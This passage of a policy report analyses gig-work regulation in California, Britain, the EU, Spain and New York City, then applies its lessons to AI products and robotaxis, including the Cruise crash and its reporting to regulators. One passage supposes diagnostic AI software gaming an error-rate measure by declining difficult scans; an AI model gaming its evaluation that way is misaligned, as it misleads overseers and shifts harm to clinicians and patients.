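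In 2019 the legislature wrote the test into a statute, Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), and extended it to unemployment insurance and the rest of the labour code. AB5 exempted many occupations, but not ride-hailing. It also let the attorney general and some city attorneys ask a court to stop misclassification. This mattered because a single driver has little reason to sue over a few thousand dollars, while the state could bring one case about more than 300,000 drivers at each company.

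California and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in 2020. On 10 August a judge ordered the companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors in violation of AB5, but the appeals court suspended the order ten days later while it considered the case. It required both chief executives to swear that their companies had plans to comply within 30 days if they lost. On 22 October it upheld the order, relying on part B alone. Voters changed the law twelve days later, before the order had taken effect.

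### Proposition 22

Uber, Lyft and other app companies had put their own measure, Proposition 22, on the November ballot. They spent $205 million on the campaign, ten times the $20.3 million that unions and other opponents raised, according to Courthouse News. They could also campaign through their own apps, which their opponents could not. LAist reports that Uber drivers at times could not pick up rides until they had tapped through a campaign message. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote, and the parties later agreed to dissolve the injunction, according to *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* on Justia.

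The measure makes an app-based driver a contractor if the company meets four conditions. The company may not set the driver's hours, require the driver to accept any particular request, bar the driver from working for rivals, or bar the driver from any other lawful job. These conditions protect the flexibility that the companies had advertised, but they do not cover matters the companies still controlled, such as fares and ratings.

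In return, drivers get a minimum payment, accident insurance and, if they drive enough hours, money towards health insurance. The minimum is 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on a trip or driving to one. California's minimum wage for large employers was $13 an hour in 2020, so the guarantee at that rate would have been $15.60. A driver who spent a third of the time waiting would have been guaranteed $10.40 for each hour logged in, plus 30 cents for each mile driven on trips. An employee would have been paid at least $13 for every hour and reimbursed for the cost of running the car.

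The companies also made the measure hard to change. The legislature can amend most of it only with a seven-eighths majority in each house and only to further its purposes, and it cannot change the drivers' contractor status without another public vote. Unions and several drivers argued that the measure unconstitutionally limited the legislature's power over compensation for injured workers. In *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that voters may also legislate on the subject. The court did not decide whether the legislature could restore drivers' injury coverage despite the amendment rules.

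Lower courts had, however, struck out a clause restricting laws that let anyone represent drivers in pay negotiations. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1340, which allows ride-hailing drivers to unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. An organisation with the support of 30% of active drivers can bargain for all of them. The state supervises the process, partly because independent businesses that agree on prices among themselves would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law.

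In exchange, the companies obtained a companion law that cut the insurance they must carry against uninsured and underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Drivers gained a chance to negotiate for better pay, but the cut removed most of the guaranteed cover for passengers and drivers hurt by an uninsured motorist.

### How much drivers earn

Both sides of the argument rely on studies of drivers' pay, but the results differ widely, mostly because researchers count different hours and costs.

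The same work can produce very different figures for a driver's hourly pay, depending on whether waiting time is counted and which expenses are deducted. Suppose a driver earns $30 for each hour spent on trips and waits for a third of the time logged in. The driver then earns $20 for each hour logged in. If the driver covers 20 miles in that hour, deducting only fuel and extra wear, at perhaps 20 cents a mile, leaves $16. Deducting the 57.5 cents a mile that the US tax authority allowed in 2020, which also covers insurance and the cost of owning the car, leaves $8.50.

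Two studies published in July 2020 disagreed about how much ride-hailing drivers in Seattle earned. *Platform Driving in Seattle*, by Hyman and colleagues, used a week of records from Uber and Lyft and found that a typical driver made about $23 an hour after expenses. *A Minimum Compensation Standard for Seattle TNC Drivers*, by Parrott and Reich, relied largely on a survey of drivers and put the figure below $10. Hyman's team had better data on hours and fares, but it mostly counted the extra costs of driving a car the driver would own anyway, which suits someone who drives the family car on Friday nights. Parrott and Reich included the full cost of the vehicle, a better fit for someone who bought a car to drive full-time.

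In California, Lyft's expert told the court that drivers had averaged more than $20 an hour in 2019 after fuel, maintenance and depreciation. *Prop 22 Depresses Wages and Deepens Inequities for California Workers* (National Equity Atlas, 2022) put net pay at $6.20 an hour, after also subtracting the value of benefits that employees would have received. Its data came from only 55 drivers, recruited with help from a drivers' group that opposed Proposition 22, so it can't show what the average driver earns. The often-quoted figure of $5.64, from Jacobs and Reich (2019), is an estimate of the minimum that Proposition 22 would guarantee, so it is consistent with drivers earning far more.

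Some studies contain errors. Zoepf and colleagues (2018), at MIT, surveyed more than 1,100 drivers and reported a median profit of $3.37 an hour. Uber's chief economist pointed out that an ambiguous survey question had probably been misread, so the study had in effect discounted many drivers' income twice. Zoepf recalculated and got $8.55 or $10, depending on the correction.

The low figures are probably closer to the truth for drivers who depend on the work, because they pay the full cost of a car and can't work only the busiest hours. But a legislature could settle much of the disagreement by making the companies release anonymised trip records, which already show how long every driver waited.

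### A settlement in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had the version of the ABC test that California copied. Its attorney general sued Uber and Lyft in 2020, and the case went to trial in May 2024. Both sides had reason to worry, because the companies had to prove all three parts of the test and the state faced a November ballot measure that could have made drivers contractors, as one had in California.

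Uber and Lyft settled on 27 June, agreeing to pay $175 million and to guarantee drivers $32.50 for each hour spent on a trip or driving to one. Drivers also earn an hour of sick pay for every 30 hours of work, up to 40 hours a year, and get accident insurance. The companies dropped the ballot measure. As in California, drivers earn nothing while waiting for a ride request. No court decided whether the drivers were employees, and New York City had also set minimum pay without settling that question.

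California's minimum wage was $16 in 2024, so Proposition 22 guaranteed drivers $19.20 an hour on trips, plus about 35 cents a mile. Even a driver who covered 20 miles in an hour of trips was guaranteed only about $26. Massachusetts drivers got a better deal under the same legal test, most likely because the state bargained while the companies still faced a judgment, whereas California voters accepted terms the companies had written themselves. A strict legal test can raise workers' pay even if no court reaches a final ruling under it, as long as companies cannot easily replace it.

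### Five facts about Uber's control

British law has a category between employee and self-employed called "worker". Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays, but not to redundancy pay or protection against unfair dismissal. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, claimed that status in a test case. Uber replied, citing the written agreements, that it was only a booking agent and that each driver made a contract directly with the passenger.

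In the UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the judges unanimously sided with the drivers on the basis of five facts:

- Uber set the fare, and drivers could not charge more.
- Uber wrote the terms of the contract, and drivers had no say in them.
- Uber watched how often drivers refused or cancelled trips, and logged them off for ten minutes if they did so too often.
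- Uber used passengers' ratings to supervise how drivers worked, and eventually dropped drivers whose ratings stayed too low.
- Uber limited contact between drivers and passengers, so that drivers could not build up customers of their own.

The court held that drivers' freedom to choose their hours did not outweigh these factors. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer while meeting Uber's standards. The court also held that judges should not begin with the written contract. Parliament had passed these laws to protect people who have little say over their terms, and a company that writes the contract alone could otherwise use it to remove that protection.

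Judges in London and California considered much the same facts but used them differently. In California the decisive question was what business Uber was in. The British ruling rested on how Uber managed its drivers, which a company can change more easily than its line of business.

Uber first said that the ruling covered only "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016", according to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*. The company said it had since changed many of the practices. But a month later, it announced that more than 70,000 British drivers would receive holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage after expenses.

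Uber applied the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip until the passenger got out. The Supreme Court had upheld a finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, in the area where they were licensed, and ready to accept trips. At the £8.91 minimum that applied from April 2021, a driver who is logged in for ten hours and on trips for six is guaranteed £53.46 under Uber's method, but £89.10 if all ten hours count.

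The argument for Uber's method is that a driver may be waiting on two apps at once, and it is unclear which company should pay for the hour. The judges in Aslam's case did not have to resolve this. As Stevens & Bolton explain, Uber had offered no evidence that drivers could take work from other operators in practice, and the court considered the option largely theoretical. The option may no longer be theoretical where several apps compete. But the apps record when a driver is logged in to each of them, so the companies could divide the cost. If drivers bear all of it, the companies have no reason to reduce waiting.

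Companies can also avoid a control test by giving up some control. The food delivery company Deliveroo changed its contracts to let riders send a substitute, almost without restriction. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that its riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, largely because the right to substitute was genuine, even though few riders used it. The change took little control away from Deliveroo, which still ran the app and set the fees.

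### The EU's presumption of employment

According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that one in five has the wrong employment status. In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which combines the British approach to contracts with a weaker form of California's burden of proof.

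Courts must go by how the work is actually done, including how software organises it, whatever the contract calls the relationship. The directive also creates a rebuttable presumption of employment. A driver must first point to facts that indicate direction and control, for example that the app sets the fare and cuts off people who refuse trips. If a court finds such facts, it presumes that the driver is an employee unless the company proves otherwise under national law. The stated reason is that the company has "a complete overview" of the facts, in particular of its own algorithms. A court can also order the company to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

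Drivers have to prove more under the European presumption than under AB5. A Californian who works for pay is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of the test, while a European driver has to show signs of control before the burden of proof shifts to the company. The presumption does not reclassify anyone automatically. It does not cover tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country extends it, and it applies only from 2 December 2026.

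Drivers' employment status also varies between countries. Every draft of the directive contained an EU-wide presumption of employment, but the final text requires each country to create its own, based on its own concept of employment, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025). Two people doing identical work for Uber in different EU countries may therefore have different employment statuses.

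### Rules for automated managers

The directive's other half may prove more useful, because most of it also protects people who really are self-employed. A platform must tell the people who work through it which automated systems it uses, what data those systems consider and how much weight the main factors carry. It may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The platform must give that person written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The person can demand a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

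These rules respond to real failures. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The court did not require proof that the company meant to punish strikers, because the system's rule was enough to show that they would lose access to shifts.

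A company could formally meet the requirement for a human decision by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to have the training and authority to overrule the system, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. An inspector could test whether these safeguards work by counting how often reviewers disagree with the software. If reviewers approve every suspension over thousands of cases, either the software is very accurate or they are not reading the files.

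Regulators already had some power over such decisions. In August 2026, before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, almost as much as the three fines under the Digital Services Act combined.

### Four countries out of 27

A directive sets goals that each country must meet by passing its own law. Haász (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

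The delay matters because people cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. A driver in Berlin still has to rely on existing German law, although German judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. The Commission can take a late government to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in protecting whistleblowers. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing ones. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for lowering protection, but someone would have to go to court to enforce that ban.

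### Spain and Glovo

Enforcement can take a long time even after a country passes a clear law, as it did in Spain. In September 2020 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that a rider for the delivery app Glovo was an employee. The government then adopted the "rider law", which took effect in August 2021 and presumes that people who deliver goods for a platform are employees if the company manages them through an algorithm. The law also gave workers' representatives the right to know how such algorithms affect working conditions.

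Deliveroo left Spain. Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed and changed its app instead, for example by letting them adjust the price of a delivery. Uber had made a similar change in California in 2020. Labour inspectors were unconvinced and fined Glovo €79 million in September 2022 and €57 million in January 2023, but the company appealed and kept using self-employed riders. Its competitor Just Eat, which employed riders, complained that obeying the law was costing it money.

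Parliament then made it a crime, punishable by up to six years in prison, to keep denying workers an employment contract after the authorities have ordered a company to stop. Prosecutors in Barcelona opened a case, and a judge summoned Glovo's co-founder, Oscar Pierre, to testify on 3 December 2024. The day before, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders. That was more than four years after the Supreme Court's ruling and more than three after the rider law took effect.

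Glovo's owner, Delivery Hero, expected the change to reduce its 2025 earnings by about €100 million. If employing riders would have cost as much in earlier years, Glovo saved around €330 million between August 2021 and December 2024. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million in contributions and fines. However, a company can contest such demands for years and may end up paying less. Delay was therefore a reasonable gamble for the company, but a much worse one for Pierre, who personally risked prison. The timing of the announcement suggests that this risk influenced the decision.

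Inspectors applied the presumption and found against Glovo, so it did not fail in court. It made the company's liability easier to prove, but it did not make the company comply while the appeals continued.

### Looking past the contract in AI cases

AI companies also write contracts that assign responsibility to somebody else, and Workday's defence is that it only sells software. Under the British approach, a judge would set that description aside and look at who chose the criteria, who could see how the software ranked an applicant, and who could change or switch it off. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin took a similar view when she let applicants argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed screening over to its software.

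The same questions would help with AI agents that spend money or send messages for a customer. A company may state in its terms that the customer is responsible for everything the agent does. But if the company alone decides which actions need approval, keeps the logs and can stop the agent at any time, it has more control than a customer who only gave the agent a one-sentence instruction.

But Uber controlled its drivers through instructions that it had written and understood. An AI developer can have every legal right to alter a model and still be unable to predict what it will do. If an agent ignores its instructions, a judge might find that no one was in control. Control can also be divided among many parties. Each of Workday's customers configures the software, so the party in control might differ from one employer to the next. And a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up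 control of later copies. Under a test based only on control, it would no longer be responsible for those copies, even though it chose to publish the weights. A better test would also cover control that a company once had and chose to give away.

Companies will probably redesign their products to pass any such test, as Deliveroo did by letting riders send substitutes. An AI company might offer settings that almost no customers change, then argue that the customers were in control. Judges would need usage data to recognize that this argument was misleading, as the states did with Instagram's "Take a Break" feature.

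### When the company holds the evidence

Shifting the burden of proof is most useful where the company has the records and the victim doesn't. Workday and its customers, for instance, can find out far more easily than a rejected applicant whether the software scored the application. If a court presumed that the software had contributed to a rejection unless the companies showed otherwise, they would have a strong reason to keep good logs.

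A presumption doesn't help people who don't know they have a claim, such as many rejected job applicants. The Platform Work Directive addresses this by requiring platforms to tell applicants about automated systems before recruitment begins. A presumption for hiring software in general would need the same notice requirement.

The harder problem is that the company may not know the answer either. Uber's records show exactly when and why it logged a driver off. But an AI developer might disclose every log, test result and line of code and still be unable to explain why a large neural network rated one applicant below another. It would then lose whether or not its product had discriminated. Some people would accept this because it rewards companies for building systems they can explain. The EU's new product liability rules also include presumptions for cases too complex for victims to prove.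 But a company has less reason to be careful if it would lose either way.

The evidence may also be divided between the developer, which knows how it trained and tested the model, and the deployer, which knows what the user typed and which settings were on. A presumption against only one of them puts the burden on a party that lacks some of the records. The directive addresses a similar problem in platform work, where companies hire riders through subcontractors. It requires countries to give those riders equal protection, where appropriate by making the platform and the subcontractor each liable for the whole claim. That works for wages because the sum owed is known and someone certainly did the work. In an AI case, the court might still not know whether either company's product had caused the harm.

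## New York City's minimum pay formula for drivers

New York City raised drivers' pay without deciding whether they were employees, so companies could go on treating them as contractors. In August 2018 a city law confirmed that the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which licenses drivers and their cars, could set a minimum payment for each trip. The minimum took effect on 1 February 2019 for companies that arrange at least 10,000 trips a day. These were Uber, Lyft, Juno and Via at the time, and are now only Uber and Lyft. Lyft challenged the rule in court and lost.

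The target was $17.22 an hour after expenses. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2018), this combined the city's $15 minimum wage with 90 cents in place of paid time off and $1.32 for payroll tax that an employer would otherwise pay. In effect, the city calculated the cost of some employee rights and added it to contractors' pay.

### The records behind the rule

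The TLC needed to know what drivers earned before it could set a minimum. It obtained records from all four companies for four typical weeks between September 2016 and October 2017. The records showed what passengers paid, what each driver received, and the miles and minutes of each driver's trips. *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers* (Parrott and Reich, 2018) used them to estimate hourly pay.

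The records did not show when drivers had logged in, so the two economists had to estimate waiting time. For drivers who worked for only one app, they treated the time from the start of the first trip to the end of the last as a shift and calculated the share of it spent with a passenger. This share, the utilisation rate, was 58% across the industry. They then divided each driver's trip time by the company's rate to estimate the driver's total working hours. A driver with 20 hours of trips at a rate of 58% would have worked about 34.5 hours.

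After deducting 58 cents a mile for the car, Parrott and Reich found that the median driver made $14.25 an hour in October 2017 and that 85% made less than $17.22. They also found that about 60% of drivers worked 30 or more hours a week, and that 80% had acquired their car at least partly to drive for a living. It therefore made sense, at least in New York, to count the full cost of the car.

The companies must now report far more, including every trip, every log-in and the location of each car. They must also give drivers a receipt for each trip listing the miles, minutes and rates. Because the city publishes much of the trip data, outsiders can also check the pay. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023) did so for a drivers' group.

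### How the formula works

The formula pays for miles and minutes with a passenger, then scales both up to cover the time without one:

minimum pay = (miles × mileage rate ÷ utilisation rate) + (minutes × time rate ÷ utilisation rate)

The original rates were $0.631 a mile, for expenses, and $0.287 a minute, or $17.22 an hour. The TLC's example was a 7.5-mile trip that takes 30 minutes. The pay before adjusting for utilisation is $4.73 for the miles plus $8.61 for the minutes, or $13.34. Dividing by the 58% utilisation rate gives $23.00. The table shows the pay for the same trip at other utilisation rates.

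| Utilisation rate | Minimum pay for the trip | Such trips in 10 hours logged in | Driver's pay for the 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $26.69 | 10 | $267 |
| 58% | $23.00 | 11.6 | $267 |
| 70% | $19.06 | 14 | $267 |

The driver is guaranteed the same amount for the day in all three cases, but the company pays $7.63 less per trip at 70% than at 50%. Idle drivers, who had previously cost a company nothing, now made every trip more expensive, so the company had a reason to keep its drivers busy.

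The TLC had planned to give each company its own utilisation rate but used a single rate for the whole industry. This weakened the incentive to keep drivers busy, especially for smaller companies. Lyft had 18% of the trips in 2018, so if it kept its drivers busier, most of the savings would go to its competitors.

### What happened to pay, fares and waiting times

*New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020) compared June 2018 with June 2019, using data on nearly 500 million trips. The companies paid at least the minimum on 96% of trips in the first month of the rule and 99% in the rest of 2019. Before the rule, about half of trips had paid less than that. The other results differed from what Parrott and Reich had predicted.

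| Outcome | Forecast in July 2018 | Measured change, June 2018 to June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' pay before expenses | Up 14% | Up 8.8% an hour, to $30.75 |
| Fares | Up 5% at most | Up 5.9% |
| Passengers' average wait | Up 12 to 15 seconds | Down about a minute, to 4.8 minutes |
| Companies' commission | From 16% to under 10% | From 15% to 12.5% |
| Utilisation | From 58% to about 62% | Up about 2% |

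The number of trips kept growing, and in the last three quarters of 2019 it was 5.9% higher than a year earlier. The increase was 3.6% in Chicago and 8.3% in Seattle, neither of which regulated drivers' pay at the time. Pay per trip rose most, by 15.4%, between the weekday rush hours, when drivers most need a minimum. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a modelling study of Manhattan, estimated that without a minimum, hourly pay drops by a third from peak to off-peak hours.

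Drivers' pay rose much less than the city had promised. Shortly before the rule took effect, Parrott, Reich and colleagues forecast in *The New York City App-based Driver Pay Standard* that 96% of drivers would gain an average of nearly $10,000 a year. Average weekly pay rose by $75, or about $3,900 a year. One likely reason is that drivers were already earning more than the forecast assumed. The TLC expected the rule to bring typical pay to $27.86 an hour before expenses, but average pay was already $28.27 before the rule began, by the 2020 study's measure.

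Even the smaller gain may not be entirely due to the formula. The city had stopped issuing most new vehicle licences in August 2018, and a state congestion charge began the day after the pay rule. Fares also rose in Chicago, which had neither a pay rule nor a cap on cars. Koustas and colleagues therefore describe their results as the "bundled effect" of several policies. Two of the three researchers had also helped design the pay rule. Still, passengers took more trips and waited less, which makes it hard to argue that the minimum wrecked the market.

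### How the companies raised the utilisation rate

Parrott and Reich expected companies to keep drivers busy mainly by recruiting fewer of them. Uber and Lyft did stop accepting new drivers in April 2019, but they later began keeping existing drivers off the app at quiet times, a practice drivers called lockouts.

Lockouts raise the utilisation rate without giving drivers more work. A driver who is locked out still loses the time he spends waiting to get back into the app, but the formula doesn't count it. By 2024 the TLC was calculating the industry's rate each January for the previous year. If it was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the coming year, and if it was lower, the formula used the actual rate. If drivers are logged in for 2 million hours and have a passenger for 1 million of them, the rate is 50%, and at the original prices the sample trip would pay $26.69 the following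 year. If the companies lock drivers out for 114,000 of the idle hours, the rate reaches 53% and the trip pays $23.00, so the companies save 14% on every trip.

Uber started locking drivers out again in May 2024, and Lyft threatened to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Some drivers said they had lost as much as half their pay. In July the city dropped its threat of new rules after both companies agreed to reduce the lockouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024).

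The companies said lockouts were rare. Bloomberg's reporters used a WhatsApp tool they built to collect reports from more than 800 drivers, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. They found lockouts at practically every hour of every day, including hours when Uber had told drivers they could work. The reports cannot show how often a typical driver lost access, because drivers who volunteer them are probably more likely than others to have had trouble.

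City officials had trouble detecting lockouts themselves because log-in records do not show whether an absent driver is at home or locked out. In the September 2024 *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates*, the New York City Comptroller had to ask the TLC for lockout data, out of concern that the companies were inflating the utilization rate before the annual review.

Uber and Lyft said the pay rule had forced them to lock drivers out (West Hawaii Today, 2024). According to Bloomberg's analysis, excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the rule did not require lockouts, and without them the companies would probably have owed drivers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more.

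The companies have a point, though. *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces* models what happens if anyone may drive whenever they like. Higher pay attracts more drivers, and the higher fares that fund it put off passengers. Both lower the utilisation rate, which raises the required pay again. With central estimates from earlier research, the formula in this model could raise earnings after vehicle costs by only about 3%, and fares would have to rise by 64% to achieve it. The model omits some factors, such as the time it takes to reach a passenger, but something similar happened to food delivery in Seattle. After the city set minimum pay, new workers soon made most of the deliveries and existing ones received fewer offers, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*.

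A company that has to pay for idle time must therefore limit how many drivers are working. It can recruit fewer drivers, which does much less damage than locking out people who have already rented a car for the week. The TLC blamed the 2024 lockouts on years of continued recruitment. Lyft said it had stopped taking on new drivers the year before.

### The 2025 revision

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) changed the formula in June 2025 (*Notice of Promulgation*, 2025). It fixed the utilisation rate for time at 53.3%, based on the most recent twelve months without lockouts, and added a separate rate of 68.5% for distance, because drivers cover fewer miles while waiting than while carrying passengers. The TLC can now change either rate only by making a new rule after public comment, so a company can no longer cut next year's pay by locking drivers out this year.

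The revision also limits lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, and each breach carries a $500 fine. Companies must report each car's position at least every 60 seconds while it is available for work, and give a reason whenever they keep a driver off the app. One of the listed reasons is "supply management", which is why companies use lockouts. The limits have exceptions for misconduct and for refusing too many trips, and a public comment to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission warned that companies could set impossible performance targets as an excuse.

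The fixed rates remove much of the formula's original incentive to keep drivers busy, because a company no longer pays more per trip when its drivers sit idle. If the share of time with a passenger fell from 53.3% to 45%, the guaranteed hourly pay for a driver's time would drop by about 16% until the TLC stepped in. The city accepted a weaker incentive so that companies would no longer be rewarded for manipulating the formula, which was probably sensible after two rounds of lockouts.

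Some drivers also earned less on some trips. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, in August 2025 the mileage rate fell from $1.414 to $1.241 per mile, while the time rate rose from $0.605 to $0.659 a minute. Pay for the sample trip rose by 32 cents, but any trip averaging more than about 19 miles an hour paid less than before. Drivers of wheelchair-accessible cars earned 48 cents less even on the sample trip.

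The current rates are $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute, including the utilisation adjustment. They took effect on 1 March 2026 under the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) and bring the sample trip to $30.05. The rate for accessible cars is $1.601 a mile. Weekly earnings have changed less than the rates. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) put the median at roughly $1,100 to $1,400 before expenses between February 2025 and January 2026, and it has stayed in much the same range since 2021.

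### Which AI products could have such a rule

The formula charged the company for average idle time whatever the cause, so the TLC never had to prove why a driver was idle, which is the most difficult part of attribution. This was possible because the apps record every trip and anyone with those records can calculate hourly pay. A sample chosen by the companies would not have been enough, since they could have left out the worst-paid trips.

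A formula also improves only what it measures. New York has a similar rule for food delivery workers. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes a city report that found that wages had risen but that the work was still unsafe and companies still cut workers off from the apps.

Some AI products have both a measurable outcome and complete records. A regulator can compare a robotaxi company's crashes with the miles its cars have driven. An AI agent that shops for its user leaves a payment record for every purchase, and customers dispute charges they did not authorise, so a regulator could cap the rate of such charges. Software that looks for cancer in mammograms gives a result for every scan, and hospitals can later check which patients had cancer.

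Other products have neither records nor an agreed measure of harm. Anyone can download a model's weights and run a companion chatbot at home. No company records those conversations, and there is no agreed way to measure whether the user has become too dependent on the chatbot. No one logs the political messages that a downloaded model writes, or knows how many votes they change. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep every conversation, but it still has no accepted way to measure the harm.

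Even where both exist, companies could manipulate the measure much as Uber and Lyft did. If a regulator judged mammogram software by its error rate, the developer could make the software decline difficult scans. Its error rate would fall, but radiologists would be left with the hardest cases. To catch this, the regulator would need a record of every scan the software declined and why, similar to the one New York now requires for drivers kept off the app.

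## Robotaxis: permits and crash reports for AI drivers

A robotaxi is a ride-hailing car driven by software, so some of the rules written for Uber already govern an AI system. California licenses robotaxi services partly through its Public Utilities Commission, which created the legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013 and has handled robotaxis in the same long-running proceeding. The state has twice used its permits to restrict robotaxis. Three weeks after a crash in October 2023, it stopped Cruise from carrying passengers. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways within a week of the incidents that prompted the order.

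### Who oversees a car without a driver

A company needs permission from two California agencies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the technology to the public commercially. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received deployment permits in September 2021 (California DMV, 2021). The Public Utilities Commission issues the permit to carry paying passengers, and that permission stops if the DMV suspends the company's driverless permit.

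Cities do not issue their own robotaxi permits, so they cannot block robotaxis by refusing one. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco had asked the commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before letting them expand. The city could not impose those requirements itself. Austin was in much the same position after Texas took over the licensing of Uber.

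The federal government does not license robotaxis before they go into service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, relies on crash reports and recalls. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that cause certain kinds of injury or damage if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies originally had a day to file the first report. Under an amended order in force since June 2025, they must report the more serious crashes within five days and the rest monthly, according to NHTSA.

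If a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and offer a remedy. For a robotaxi, this usually means sending new software to the whole fleet, which may not require a garage visit. NHTSA can order a recall, but if the company resists, the agency has to prove the defect. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, however, the company has to prove that it has fixed the problem.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

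At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in central San Francisco and drove away. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired, found that the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before the crash. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car had also failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane.

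More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. In a report that Cruise published, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it had hired, found that staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account, stating that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped and that the department learned of the later movement from another government agency.

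The Public Utilities Commission received only a telephone call that day, in which a Cruise employee described the crash to one of its analysts and left out the dragging. The commission asked for footage on 5 October and received the full video two weeks later, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). In the meantime, the DMV told it that a longer video existed. The overlap between the two regulators' powers exposed the omission, although companies often complain that such overlap duplicates work.

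NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but neither Cruise's written report that day nor the update it filed eight days later mentioned the dragging. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise first reported the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, after the story had become public.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them in the briefings. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Both can be right, because the firm assessed what staff said in the meetings and the charge concerned the written report. California's regulators did not have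 to settle whether Cruise intended to mislead them, because the commission's rules forbid misleading it by omission regardless of intent. Such a rule would also cover an honest mistake like the one Uber made in reporting to London's regulator.

### The fines and the permit

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while it did. Uber, by contrast, kept operating in London throughout its appeals. On 26 October Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city, and in November it recalled all 950 of its vehicles to update their software, according to Newsday.

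The fines came much later.

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 | False record in a federal investigation |

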